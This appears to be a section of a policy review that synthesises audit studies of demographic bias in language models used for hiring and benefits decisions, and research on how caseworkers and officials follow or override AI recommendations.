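Nine of the 29 models had no post-training. Wang and colleagues matched these with later, post-trained versions to make ten before-and-after pairs, using one of the nine twice. The two models in each pair have the same design, so a difference between them probably comes from post-training.

The advantage for women and for Black candidates grew about fivefold, and the disability penalty grew about two and a half times. These increases are the main evidence for the claim in the paper's title that alignment, the part of post-training meant to instil human norms, amplifies the role of group membership.

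However, the models without post-training chose almost at random, and even a candidate's grades and experience had little effect. Post-training also made the models three to five times more responsive to every qualification. The last two columns below use the study's coefficients to express each group effect in months of work experience.

| Trait | Log-odds before | Log-odds after | Months of experience before | Months of experience after |
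|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | +0.026 | +0.126 | +3.3 | +3.8 |
| Black | +0.019 | +0.096 | +2.4 | +2.9 |
| Disabled | −0.035 | −0.087 | −4.4 | −2.6 |

Relative to the effect of work experience, the advantages hardly grew and the disability penalty shrank by about 40%. Post-training clearly made group membership matter more between equally qualified candidates. But much of this increase may have occurred because post-training taught the models to act on what they read and on weak preferences they already had.

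To find out why disabled candidates gained least, Wang and colleagues looked at Olmo 3, the only model family in the study whose training data are fully public. They used another model to classify 110,295 safety examples from its post-training data. Disability appeared in 4.6% of them, race in 5.1% and gender in 5.8%. The gap was wider among examples that argued for a group's equal standing, where disability appeared 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

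They also took two candidates who were both White, male and non-disabled, changed one label on the first, and measured how far this pushed the larger Olmo 3 model's internal state toward choosing that candidate. At the model's final layer, post-training increased this push by 0.44 for race and 0.27 for gender, but reduced it by 0.08 for disability. Averaged over all layers, post-training increased the push for disability by 0.05, still the smallest shift of the three.

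The evidence doesn't prove that a shortage of examples about disability caused the penalty. It is a correlation across three groups in one family of models, and the safety examples make up only about 5% of the post-training set. The internal measurements describe the preference but don't explain where it came from. Comparing models before and after post-training also cannot identify which stage was responsible. A proper test would be to train the same model twice, once with many more examples about disability, and then repeat the hiring experiment on both versions.

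*A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that post-training reduced, rather than increased, the overall size of models' biases and did not change their direction. Many of these biases reflected a Western view of the world. In both studies, the biases had the same direction before post-training.

### Yes-or-no answers about one applicant

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* tested models in a way closer to how a public body would use them. It asked 14 models whether to advance a single applicant to a phone interview, and changed the name to suggest another race or sex. Each model judged 24,024 pairs in the race test, and 13 of the models judged twice as many in the sex test. The table shows six of the models.

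| Model and release date | Share of yes answers (race test) | Black minus White, percentage points | Women minus men, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, May 2023 | 91% | −2.1 | −1.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku, March 2024 | 25% | +0.4 (not significant) | +5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, July 2024 | 42% | +3.0 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, February 2026 | 49% | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, March 2026 | 78% | +0.1 (not significant) | −0.1 (not significant) |
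| GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 65% | +1.6 | +0.7 |

GPT-3.5-turbo was the only model that significantly favoured White applicants or men. All the later models either favoured Black applicants and women or showed no significant gap. The authors describe this as a reversal between generations, but GPT-3.5-turbo is the only model in the older generation. Claude 2.0 also dates from 2023 and favoured Black candidates in the test by Tamkin and colleagues, so the company and its training methods may matter more than the year.

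Most of these gaps are small by the usual standards. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap on race gives an impact ratio of about 0.98. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which answered yes for about 22% of men and 28% of women. Its impact ratio for men is 0.79, just below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found even less difference between groups. In their yes-or-no hiring test, the models approved 56% of applications. The gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, and the margin of error included zero. A candidate's position in a list mattered about as much as any demographic difference they measured. But they used only 12 basic profiles in each field, so a model might still treat groups differently on kinds of application the profiles didn't cover.

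Neither of these studies tested disability, because a name cannot indicate it. The name-based tests that gave the most reassuring results therefore leave out disabled people, the group that did worst in the study by Wang and colleagues.

### Eligibility questions after a real conversation

The most direct test on benefits measured whether a model's answer depends on how a person writes. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) used 8,011 real conversations between various chatbots and 1,396 people who had reported their sex, ethnicity, age and other characteristics. The researchers added the same new question to the end of each conversation, as if the person had asked it, and recorded the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no".

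For benefits, the researchers wrote two questions about each of 50 US programmes, one whose correct answer was yes and one whose correct answer was no. In a typical question, the model was given a few facts about a person, such as being a relative of an honourably discharged veteran, and had to say whether that person was eligible for a particular kind of life insurance. The questions contained everything relevant to eligibility, so the earlier conversation should not have affected the answers. They tested two open models, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.

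Each group has two scores. The sensitivity score is the share of questions on which answers to that group differed significantly from answers to a reference group, such as men or White people. The bias score measures whether the differences were in the same direction across all the questions.

Llama 3 and Qwen3 were both sensitive to users' ethnicity and gender in every field tested, including benefits, medicine, law, politics and salaries. In some fields, more than half of the questions produced different answers for women and men or for Black and White users. Chance cannot explain results this large, since it would make only about five in 100 questions look significant. Qwen3 was much more sensitive than Llama 3 on benefits.

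The bias scores for benefits were much smaller. Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they were eligible, but the differences were at most about 0.05 in log-odds. A difference of that size would lower a person's chance of being told they are eligible from 50% to about 49%.

### How high sensitivity can go with a small average bias

Differences on separate questions can cancel out. Suppose that on 30 of the 100 questions a model is more favourable to women, by 0.20 in log-odds, that on another 30 it is less favourable, by 0.25, and that on the other 40 it treats women and men alike. If all 60 differences are significant, the sensitivity score is 60%. The average bias is

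(30 × 0.20 − 30 × 0.25) / 100 = −0.015

which lowers a 50% chance to 49.6%.

A tendency to answer "yes" can have the same effect. Some questions asked whether the person was eligible, and others asked whether anything might disqualify them. If a model said yes slightly more often after conversations with women, it would help them on eligibility questions and harm them on disqualification questions. Kearney and colleagues balanced their questions so that yes and no were equally favourable overall, which removes this tendency's effect from the bias score but not from the sensitivity score.

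Because there are thousands of conversations for each question, a sensitivity score can count a difference of a fraction of a percentage point the same as a difference of 20 points.

The average over 100 questions is little comfort to a claimant who asks about one benefit, because an error in favour of another woman on a different programme doesn't help her. An agency that uses a model for a single benefit should look at the difference between groups on that benefit.

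These results may not be due to style, because women and men in the dataset may have talked about different things, and some people may have stated their sex or ethnicity outright. Many of the conversations were also about values or controversial subjects, which have little to do with a benefits claim. A caseworker's tool would not normally receive a claimant's old chats, but it would receive letters, statements and transcripts in the claimant's own words. A chatbot for the public would have everything the person had typed so far.

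### The tests in English and Dutch

For *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), Huijzer and Chen worked with UWV, the Dutch government agency for employment and social security. They took the 70 decisions that Tamkin and colleagues had written, removed the American references, translated them into Dutch and gave both versions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The applicants were 25, 45 or 65 years old, male or female, and from one of six backgrounds, which the researchers either stated or suggested with a name.

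When the prompt stated a person's gender, age or race, both models favoured women, younger people and African-Americans in both languages. Names usually had a smaller effect. Claude 2.0, which comes from a different company, showed a similar pattern.

Huijzer and Chen compared every background with European-Americans. Subtracting the result for Dutch applicants gives a comparison that is more useful to a Dutch agency. These are the figures in log-odds for prompts in Dutch with a stated background:

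| Applicant's background, compared with Dutch | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| African-American | +0.51 | +0.36 |
| Moroccan | +0.14 | +0.17 |
| Turkish | −0.06 | +0.03 |
| European-American | +0.13 | −0.05 |

African-Americans, who are probably a very small share of UWV's claimants, had the largest advantage. Moroccan applicants did somewhat better than Dutch applicants, and Turkish applicants did about the same. Huijzer and Chen's significance tests compare each group with European-Americans, so the smaller figures in this table may be due to chance. A Dutch agency that relied on American tests of Black and White names would learn little about the groups it serves.

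In one condition, GPT-4o's average chance of a yes was 19 percentage points higher for African-Americans than for European-Americans. That figure covers only the 10 of 70 decisions where the average chance of a yes was between 5% and 95%. Over all 70, the gap was 3.7 points. This smaller figure mostly reflects easy cases, because the answer in the other 60 was nearly certain whoever was applying. The 19-point gap is a better guide to borderline claims, but ten decisions are too few to establish how large the gap would be on others.

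The researchers also had the models summarise each text, removed the words that revealed the person's group, and asked the same yes-or-no question about the summary. They found almost no differences between groups. In the English care-notes study, by contrast, one model described women's needs more mildly than men's. But that study used different models, and years of case notes give a model much more to drop or soften than the Dutch test's texts of about 120 words.

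### Results that found little difference

In *Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models Still Form Biased Associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues ran the original 70 decisions on GPT-4 in December 2023. When the prompt stated the person's race, yes answers made up 89.2% of the total for White people and 90.8% for Black people. The rates were 89.5% for men and 90.3% for women. When a name replaced the stated race, the rates for all five racial groups were between 88.5% and 89.2%.

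GPT-4 answered yes in about nine cases in ten, so few cases can have been close to the threshold. A move from 89.2% to 90.8% is 0.18 in log-odds, which would raise a 50% chance to 54%. The result is therefore compatible with a moderate preference for Black applicants that would be visible in harder cases. An auditor who looked only at these selection rates would see no problem.

The same model showed strong stereotypes in other tasks. When it had to match words with groups, it scored 0.997 for disability, out of a maximum of 1. Bai and colleagues also asked it to divide two roles between two people, such as leading a workshop on careers and leading one on the home. It showed less bias when they asked for a yes or no about one person at a time. This is mildly encouraging for using yes-or-no questions in casework, but the evidence comes from one old model and from tasks unlike a benefits claim.

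A model can also give paired applicants different answers in many cases even when the overall gap between groups is near zero. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, GPT-oss-120b had no significant racial gap, yet the two applicants received different answers in 2,803 of 24,024 pairs (12%), with each race favored about equally often. Some of these differences probably come from the model's ordinary inconsistency, but the paper's statistics cannot separate them from differences caused by names that helped some applicants and hurt others.

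### Aid, housing, migration and emergency calls

Lukk's study of requests for financial help is the closest to a welfare test of recent models. He varied people's names and the reasons they needed money. Each model had $10,000 to divide. On average, people who had lost a job through no fault of their own, or had a similar misfortune, received $469 more than people who had made a voluntary choice such as quitting. People who had made a voluntary choice received $691 more than people whose trouble came from a stigmatised cause such as drinking. People in this last group received $795 more if they said they had started treatment.

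These amounts are several times the $121 racial gap he found with disguised prompts. They also resemble how survey respondents judge who deserves help. This might be acceptable in a discretionary charity, but in a statutory benefit the cause of someone's need matters only where the law makes it relevant. If a model marks down people who mention alcoholism when the rules do not make it relevant, it will refuse some people who are entitled to the benefit. People with mental illness may be among the most likely to mention such things. A test that swapped only names would not detect this problem.

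In housing, *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) describes an earlier audit in which GPT-4 steered home-seekers of different races toward different areas. When users gave no race, its recommendations were closest to those it gave White users. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports that landlords have begun to use language models to screen messages from tenants and summarise applications, and that no known guidelines require a test for dialect bias before release.

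Few studies in this area use real files. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) uses notes from a nonprofit that works with homeless people to compare how well Llama models predict housing placements for different groups. The notes had no names or detailed locations, but removing these does not guarantee equal accuracy, because a model has fewer examples to learn from for a small group, and different groups may find housing in different ways.

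*Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT models chose between hypothetical immigrants. The models slightly favoured women, as human participants did, and most countries of origin had no significant effect. Their written answers included statements that gender should not influence the decision, but also clear judgements about applicants based on where they came from. The models included GPT-3.5, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

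Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, asked 11 leading models to rank the urgency of emergency calls on a five-level scale, in English and Mandarin. They changed only a detail about the person's religious appearance, gender or race. The detail affected the ranking when the seriousness of the incident was ambiguous, but mostly did not when the call made the priority clear. Religious appearance had the largest effect. Some differences went against the usual stereotype.

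This agrees with the Dutch result and with the arithmetic of thresholds, so an agency looking for group differences should focus its testing on doubtful cases.

### Why the studies disagree about direction

Several teams tested GPT-3.5 and got different results. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* found that it favoured White applicants and men, while Huijzer and Chen found that it favoured African-Americans and women. Lukk recounts an experiment by Nghiem and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 and another model preferred women when choosing among candidates but gave women lower salaries when judging candidates one at a time.

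Some of this comes from how the prompt signals a person's group. Huijzer and Chen found that GPT-3.5 favored African-Americans when the prompt stated their background, but with names in English the preference was much smaller and not statistically significant. Post-training seems to have made models careful when race or sex is explicit, but a name or dialect may not have the same effect. Hofmann and colleagues, cited by Lukk, found that models openly expressed positive attitudes about African Americans but associated very negative ones with African American dialect.

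The format of the task can also affect the results. When Lukk's 14 models rated requests for aid one at a time, they gave Black, Hispanic and Asian people slightly higher scores than White people. When the same models compared requests side by side, they ranked Asian people slightly lower. Lukk concludes that differences in format could explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies. Vohra and Ravikiran tested for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage and did not find it. When they repeated the test with Lukk's materials, the results pointed in the same directions as his but were too imprecise to confirm them. The format effect may therefore be specific to requests for charity, or to the way Lukk wrote them.

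Bias also varies between models. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite an audit of decisions involving social class in which the rate of bias ranged from 0.4% to 33.8% across leading models. Two careful studies of different models can therefore easily reach opposite conclusions, and a deployer cannot rely on an average across models it does not use.

### When the advantage goes to a disadvantaged group

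A preference for Black applicants or women is still a group difference. In 100 contests between equally qualified men and women, the models studied by Wang and colleagues would choose 53 women and 47 men, so about three men would lose a place they would have won under equal treatment. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* also makes the point that a screener which systematically favours either group fails the basic requirement of equal treatment.

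A model's preference for Black applicants might make overall results fairer, since human employers in the field experiments gave Black applicants 32% fewer positive responses, but it is an unreliable way to offset discrimination. The model applies the preference without information about whether a given employer discriminates. Nobody chose the size of the preference, and it can disappear or reverse when the supplier replaces the model. It also does nothing for disabled applicants, who face the largest penalty from human employers and, on average, a further one from the models. A public body that wants to correct a past disadvantage can adopt an open policy that people can examine and challenge.

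A small preference for a group that other institutions often turn away probably does less harm than an equal preference against it, because people in that group have fewer alternatives. This makes preferences against the group more urgent to fix, but it doesn't justify leaving preferences in its favor out of an audit.

### When many deployers use the same model

An applicant rejected by one employer can normally try another, but this helps less if both use the same screening software. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers, all screened by one company, pymetrics. Applicants played computer games, and a statistical model, not a language model, scored them and recommended whether to consider them further.

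On average, the software recommended rejecting 42% of applications. Among people who applied for ten positions, it recommended rejecting 4% every time. If each application had an independent 42% chance of this result, it would have happened to about one person in 6,000. Part of the difference must be due to people who were a poor match for all ten jobs, but the software also reused people's game results for up to 330 days, and some employers shared the same scoring model. When Bommasani and colleagues simulated every applicant applying for every position, everyone got at least one favorable recommendation, so some people who were rejected all ten times would apparently have done better by applying for other positions.

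The records also show that an average can hide group differences. Across all applications, the software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. But when each position was checked separately, about 11% had a significant gap that failed the rule for Black applicants. Those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants. An agency that tests a language model on a mixture of benefits could likewise miss gaps in individual benefits.

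*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a shared algorithm need not leave more people without a job. If ten firms rank candidates identically, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the next, and so on until the jobs are full. The same number of people would be left out if the firms used ten different rankings, although they may be different people. It would be especially troubling if those left out by the shared algorithm came disproportionately from one race or sex.

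That defence works only where the number of places is fixed. Benefits have no such limit, and when an agency wrongly refuses one claimant, nobody else receives the money instead. Suppose five public bodies each wrongly refuse 10% of the entitled people who apply to them. If their errors are independent, only one in 100,000 people entitled to all five benefits would be wrongly refused all five. If the bodies all use the same model and it wrongly refuses the same people each time, the figure could be as high as one in ten.

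The real figure would be in between, because the agencies would ask different questions and hold different files. But some causes of error, such as an unusual way of writing, a garbled transcript or a disclosed disability, would affect the same claimant at more than one agency. Buying models from different suppliers may not help much. Wang and colleagues note that discrimination by human employers is concentrated in a minority of firms, whereas the preferences they measured appeared in models from every company they tested.

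## What officials do with a recommendation

Agencies that use models in casework usually say that a person makes the final decision, as Nevada's employment department does about its unemployment appeals. Human review protects claimants only if officials reject wrong recommendations and accept correct ones, and researchers have begun to measure how often they do.

Officials can misuse a recommendation in three ways. Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means accepting a wrong recommendation that a proper check would have exposed. Under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, means rejecting a correct one. Selective adherence means following the same advice more readily for one group than for another. For example, an official might accept a recommendation to refuse a claim when the claimant is foreign but question it when the claimant is local. This can produce different outcomes for the two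 groups even if the model treats everyone alike.

### How often officials err without a model

Officials make many mistakes on their own. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 44% of denials of food assistance under the US programme SNAP are incorrect. It also cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of decisions in the federal workers' compensation system contain errors.

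Both figures have limitations. The 44% comes from federal statistics on "case and procedural" errors, so it probably includes people who were not entitled to payment but whom the agency refused in the wrong way. The share of refused people who should have been paid is presumably lower. The workers' compensation estimate comes from a 2008 audit report.

Officials are also inconsistent. Magesh and colleagues describe a "benefits roulette" in which the outcome may depend more on who decides a case than on its facts. This is partly because the rules are long and hard to learn. Colorado's code on labour and employment runs to nearly 400,000 words, and one Californian adjudicator still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years in the job.

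A tool that is right 90% of the time could improve on some agencies' current decisions. To find out, an agency would have to measure how often its own officials wrongly refuse claimants in each group. Otherwise it can't tell whether the tool narrows or widens an existing gap between groups.

### Food assistance questions in Los Angeles

The best measurements of over-reliance and under-reliance in public benefits come from *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026), which tested 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles on California's food assistance rules. Each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about hypothetical clients, such as whether a client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The questions covered errors that appear often in federal quality-control data, and at least two specialists confirmed the correct answer to each.

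The researchers randomly assigned 31 of the caseworkers to answer the questions without help. This group got 49% right, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. The other 94 caseworkers saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question. The researchers had collected correct and wrong suggestions from real models beforehand, so they could set the accuracy of each person's chatbot anywhere from 53% to 100%.

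| Chatbot's accuracy | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49.0% |
| 53–73% | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 76.3% |

The best chatbots raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points, to 76%, but the caseworkers could have scored at least 96% by copying every suggestion. Once a chatbot's accuracy passed about 80%, further improvements did little to raise caseworkers' accuracy. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

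Wrong suggestions made caseworkers much less accurate. The researchers had a plausible wrong suggestion for 35 of the questions, and on those they compared caseworkers who saw it with caseworkers who saw a correct suggestion or none. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how accurate a chatbot would need to be for its correct suggestions to help as much as its wrong ones hurt.

| Difficulty | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even accuracy |
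|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 questions) | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% | 81% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% | 56% |
| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% | 17% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% | 36% |

Even a poor chatbot helps caseworkers with hard questions, because they answer few of those correctly on their own. When a question is easy, the caseworker would probably have been right anyway, so a correct suggestion helps little and a wrong one can do a lot of harm. An official who handles a single benefit every day will find most questions easy, so a tool might have to be right about four times in five to do no harm.

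That estimate is rough because it depends on four questions. For comparison, the chatbot that the company Nava built for these caseworkers got 85% of the study's questions right in multiple-choice form and 76% when answering in its own words. It would probably score higher on questions that people find easy.

The caseworkers could not tell how accurate their chatbot was. Their estimates had almost no correlation (0.04) with its real accuracy, and they reported following about 70% of its suggestions however accurate it was. They seem to have agreed out of general habit rather than judging each suggestion. The typical question also took about as long with a suggestion (37 seconds) as without one (38 seconds).

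Changing the hypothetical client's age or gender had no significant effect on caseworkers' accuracy when the correct answer stayed the same. This is mildly reassuring, but caseworkers' opinions of a client have little chance to affect their answers on a multiple-choice test about rules.

The participants worked for nonprofits that help people apply for a dozen or more programmes. They do not rule on claims, and they said only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. The researchers also picked the most convincing wrong suggestions they could find, which probably made the harm look larger than it would be with a chatbot's ordinary mistakes.

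Gosciak and colleagues conclude that it is a much bigger problem when caseworkers fail to use correct suggestions than when they accept wrong ones. This is reasonable for generalists facing hard questions. It is less convincing for officials who decide claims, because they know the rules better and because accepting a wrong "deny" takes money from a claimant.

### Unemployment adjudicators in Colorado

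Magesh and colleagues tested Colorado adjudicators on real claims. When a worker and an employer disagree about why a job ended, an adjudicator sends one or both of them further questions before deciding. The researchers adapted a small version of Llama 3 to suggest topics to ask about and draft the questions, but it did not recommend an outcome.

Eight adjudicators worked through 200 old claims from people who had quit their jobs, alternating between weeks with the model and weeks without it. Each claim went to four adjudicators, two of whom had the model. In a third condition, the model wrote the questionnaires alone. Six members of the agency's quality-assurance staff and senior management then compared pairs of questionnaires for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them. Some pairs included the questionnaire the agency had originally sent.

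| Comparison | Reviewers' preference | Number of comparisons | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone against original | Model 54%, original 31%, equal 14% | 90 | 0.1 |
| Adjudicators without the model against original | Adjudicators 56%, original 26% | 105 | 0.001 |
| Adjudicators with the model against adjudicators without it | No clear preference | 750 | 0.37 |
| Adjudicators with the model against model alone | Adjudicators with the model | 202 | Below 0.001 |

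The adjudicators did better than the agency's old records even without the model, and having the model did not improve their performance. An agency that had compared the model only with its old records would probably have bought it. The adjudicators may have done better because the agency sent its stronger staff, or because people work more carefully when researchers are watching and there is no backlog. The model's lead over the old records is less certain than the paper's summary suggests, since its p-value of 0.1 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

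The model saved an average of four seconds per questionnaire, which is indistinguishable from zero. Adjudicators produced a first draft faster but then spent time editing it. All eight still rated the tool as useful and half believed it saved time, so user satisfaction is poor evidence that a tool works.

The model may have made the adjudicators' questionnaires more similar in quality. Two adjudicators said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. When the adjudicators worked without the model, reviewers rated these two people's questionnaires well below their colleagues'. When they used it, the gap disappeared. Magesh and colleagues suggest that such tools could help less experienced staff in particular, but they grouped the adjudicators by opinion of the tool, not by experience, and the result depends on two people. The trial did not measure whether rulings became more consistent.

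The adjudicators usually edited the questionnaires the model drafted, and their edits improved them. They sent the draft unchanged 22% of the time and discarded it almost entirely only 1% of the time. This is the most encouraging evidence here about human review, but it may not apply to recommendations to deny. Rejecting one means disagreeing with the tool about the result, while rewording a draft question is a normal part of the job.

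### Hiring advice biased by race

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave people deliberately biased recommendations. They recruited 575 people online in the United States to screen applicants for 16 occupations, and analysed the choices of the 528 with usable data. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers excluded any round in which a participant chose that person.

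Participants therefore had to choose either two White applicants and one from the other group, or the reverse. They did the first round without advice. In later rounds they saw recommendations that the researchers had written to look as if they came from an AI system. Some were neutral. Some moderately favoured one group, at rates taken from tests of real models. Others severely favoured one group, recommending both of its members and neither member of the other group.

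These are the results for well-paid occupations such as nurse practitioner and sales engineer. The selection rates in the last two columns follow from the first.

| Recommendations | Chose two White applicants | Selection rate, White | Selection rate, other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 75% | 75% |
| Neutral | 49% | 74% | 76% |
| Moderately favour White | 75% | 88% | 63% |
| Severely favour White | 90% | 95% | 55% |
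| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 63% | 88% |
| Severely favour the other group | 9% | 55% | 95% |

Participants treated the groups equally when they had no advice, but they reproduced the bias in moderately biased advice almost exactly. The recommendations favoured White applicants about 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time. This gives an impact ratio of 0.71, which fails the four-fifths rule. The ratio fell to 0.58 with severely biased advice, close to the lowest value the design allowed (0.5).

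Distrusting the advice only partly protected participants from its influence. Those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them hardly changed their choices when the advice followed a familiar stereotype, favouring White applicants for well-paid jobs and the other group for badly paid ones. When the advice was severely biased the other way, their choices moved by 49 percentage points. Perhaps they noticed and resisted the familiar bias but did not recognise the unfamiliar one. Taking a test of unconscious associations before the task shifted choices by up to 13%, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

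The experiment probably overstates how far people would follow bad advice about real claims. Because the four main applicants were equally good, participants could use the recommendation to break a tie without choosing a worse applicant. The unsuitable applicant never received a recommendation, so Wilson and colleagues did not test whether people would pick a recommended applicant who was clearly worse. Most participants also had little or no experience of hiring, and all the applicants were men.

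Tie-breaking still matters in casework because models' answers shift most with a person's group when files are borderline. Models' preferences in hiring tests are mostly much smaller than the ones Wilson and colleagues created. Their results suggest that reviewers would let a small bias in recommendations produce a small gap in decisions rather than correct it.

### Following advice for some groups and not others

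Professionals with preferences of their own behave differently. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 1,411 human resources and banking staff in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had done timed sums and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. Each decision-maker's pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

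About a third of the deciders worked without a prediction system. Another third had a "generic" system that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest had a "fair" system that ignored both traits. Both systems were statistical models, not language models, and showed how much weight each characteristic carried. The researchers told the deciders that relying on the generic system might lead them to discriminate.

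Deciders were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, so the warning apparently made little difference. Their review did not prevent the generic system's discrimination. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality. Before choosing, 60% of the deciders said they preferred German applicants, and both Germans and Italians tended to favor their own nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that deciders also overrode the fair system's advice to suit such preferences.

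In the project's public summaries, EU Policy Lab, a European Commission group, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice" (2024) and stressed that they followed fair and unfair systems equally (2025). Both can be true if overseers followed each kind of system only a little. They had money at stake and could see real differences between applicants, so they had more reason than the participants in Wilson's experiment to use their own judgement, but using it did not make them fair.

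Selective adherence can turn equal treatment by a model into unequal decisions. Suppose two groups each contain 500 entitled claimants, and a model wrongly recommends refusing 50 people in each. Officials check these recommendations more closely for the first group and overturn 40 of them, but they overturn only 20 for the second. The final rate of wrongful refusal is 2% in the first group and 6% in the second, a difference that a matched test of the model would not detect.

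Some evidence on how officials use recommendations comes from older risk scores in courts. The review *Man and machine* (2026) cites an experiment by Green and Chen in which algorithmic advice made people's predictions about defendants more accurate but affected high-risk Black and White defendants differently. It also discusses research that linked race to longer sentences for Black convicts, which suggests that bias may explain some of the judges' departures from the recommendations.

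Reported influence varies widely between these studies, but they measure it differently. Participants in one laboratory experiment changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing advice, while judges in a trial of one tool followed its recommendations 70% of the time. The judges would presumably have made many of the same decisions without the tool, so the 70% includes agreement that the tool did not cause.

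### Time, order and the effort of disagreeing

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) reports, citing earlier research, that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance. Benefits casework often involves both, and Nevada once estimated that checking a draft would take only three to five minutes. Wilson and colleagues gave everybody the same four-minute limit, so their results can't show how much the limit mattered.

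According to *Computer Says No* (2021), a lighter mental workload reduces over-reliance on a tool's recommendations. So does personal accountability, because people who expect to answer for a decision examine it more thoroughly. If an agency uses the time a tool saves to give each official more cases, officials may become less likely to catch the tool's mistakes.

Accountability can also make people rely too little on recommendations. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment in which workers relied less on AI recommendations out of concern for their image. An official who worries about looking lazy or replaceable might likewise reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found less automation bias among people at the US Military Academy than among the general public. It concludes that reducing over-reliance does not automatically reduce under-reliance. A warning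 that a tool makes mistakes could therefore also lead officials to reject more of its correct recommendations.

The order in which an official reads the recommendation and the case file probably matters too, though none of the experiments above varied it. An official who sees "deny" first may read the file for reasons to deny and not look for facts that the recommendation leaves out. Nevada's referees are less exposed to this because they hear the case before they see a draft.

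Officials can limit this by recording a provisional answer before they see the recommendation. The workers in *Barriers to AI Adoption* did so, and the researchers could then measure how often the advice changed an answer and whether the change was an improvement. Most of the time savings disappear, because officials have to read every file in full, but an agency could still do this for a random sample of cases.

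Disagreeing with a tool usually takes more work than agreeing. In Nevada, a referee who rejects a draft has to revise it, and the rejection triggers an investigation by the department. The investigation may well improve the tool, but it also gives a busy referee a reason to sign in doubtful cases. Participants interviewed by Gaudeul and colleagues asked for better guidance on when to override a system. They also said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted.

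### What would show that review works

None of these experiments tested officials ruling on real claims with a language model's yes-or-no recommendation in front of them. An agency that relies on human review therefore has to collect its own evidence. (Legal tests of whether a person's involvement is meaningful are a separate matter, which a later section covers.)

The override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject, is the easiest figure for agencies to produce, but it shows little on its own. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations and 900 are correct.

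| | Never overrules | Overrules at random | Overrules after checking the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 0 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 0 of 900 | 90 of 900 | 30 of 900 |
| Override rate | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Final decisions that are correct | 90% | 82% | 94% |

Two of these officials have the same override rate, but one makes the model's results worse and the other improves them. An override rate of zero is a bad sign unless the model is nearly perfect.

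Review works if officials overturn wrong recommendations much more often than correct ones, and do so equally well for every group. To measure this, an agency needs cases whose correct answer it already knows. It could have experienced staff decide closed claims again from the full file, then run those claims through the model. Officials would receive the claims and the model's recommendations as ordinary work, but the agency would not send out decision letters. The model's own mistakes make a better test than deliberately reversed recommendations, because a reversed answer in a clear case is too easy to spot.

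Some officials should decide the same claims without a recommendation, as in Colorado. Otherwise the agency cannot tell how the advice changes decisions. Gosciak and colleagues note that people working with AI have tended to do worse than the better of the two alone, so the agency should also compare the final decisions with the model's unedited answers.

An experiment can detect selective adherence only if it varies both the person and the advice. The parole experiment in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) had participants judge 16 cases covering every combination of sex, ethnicity, reoffending, and a recommendation to grant or deny parole. Researchers can use this design to test whether a recommendation to deny parole changes more decisions for one ethnic group than for another.

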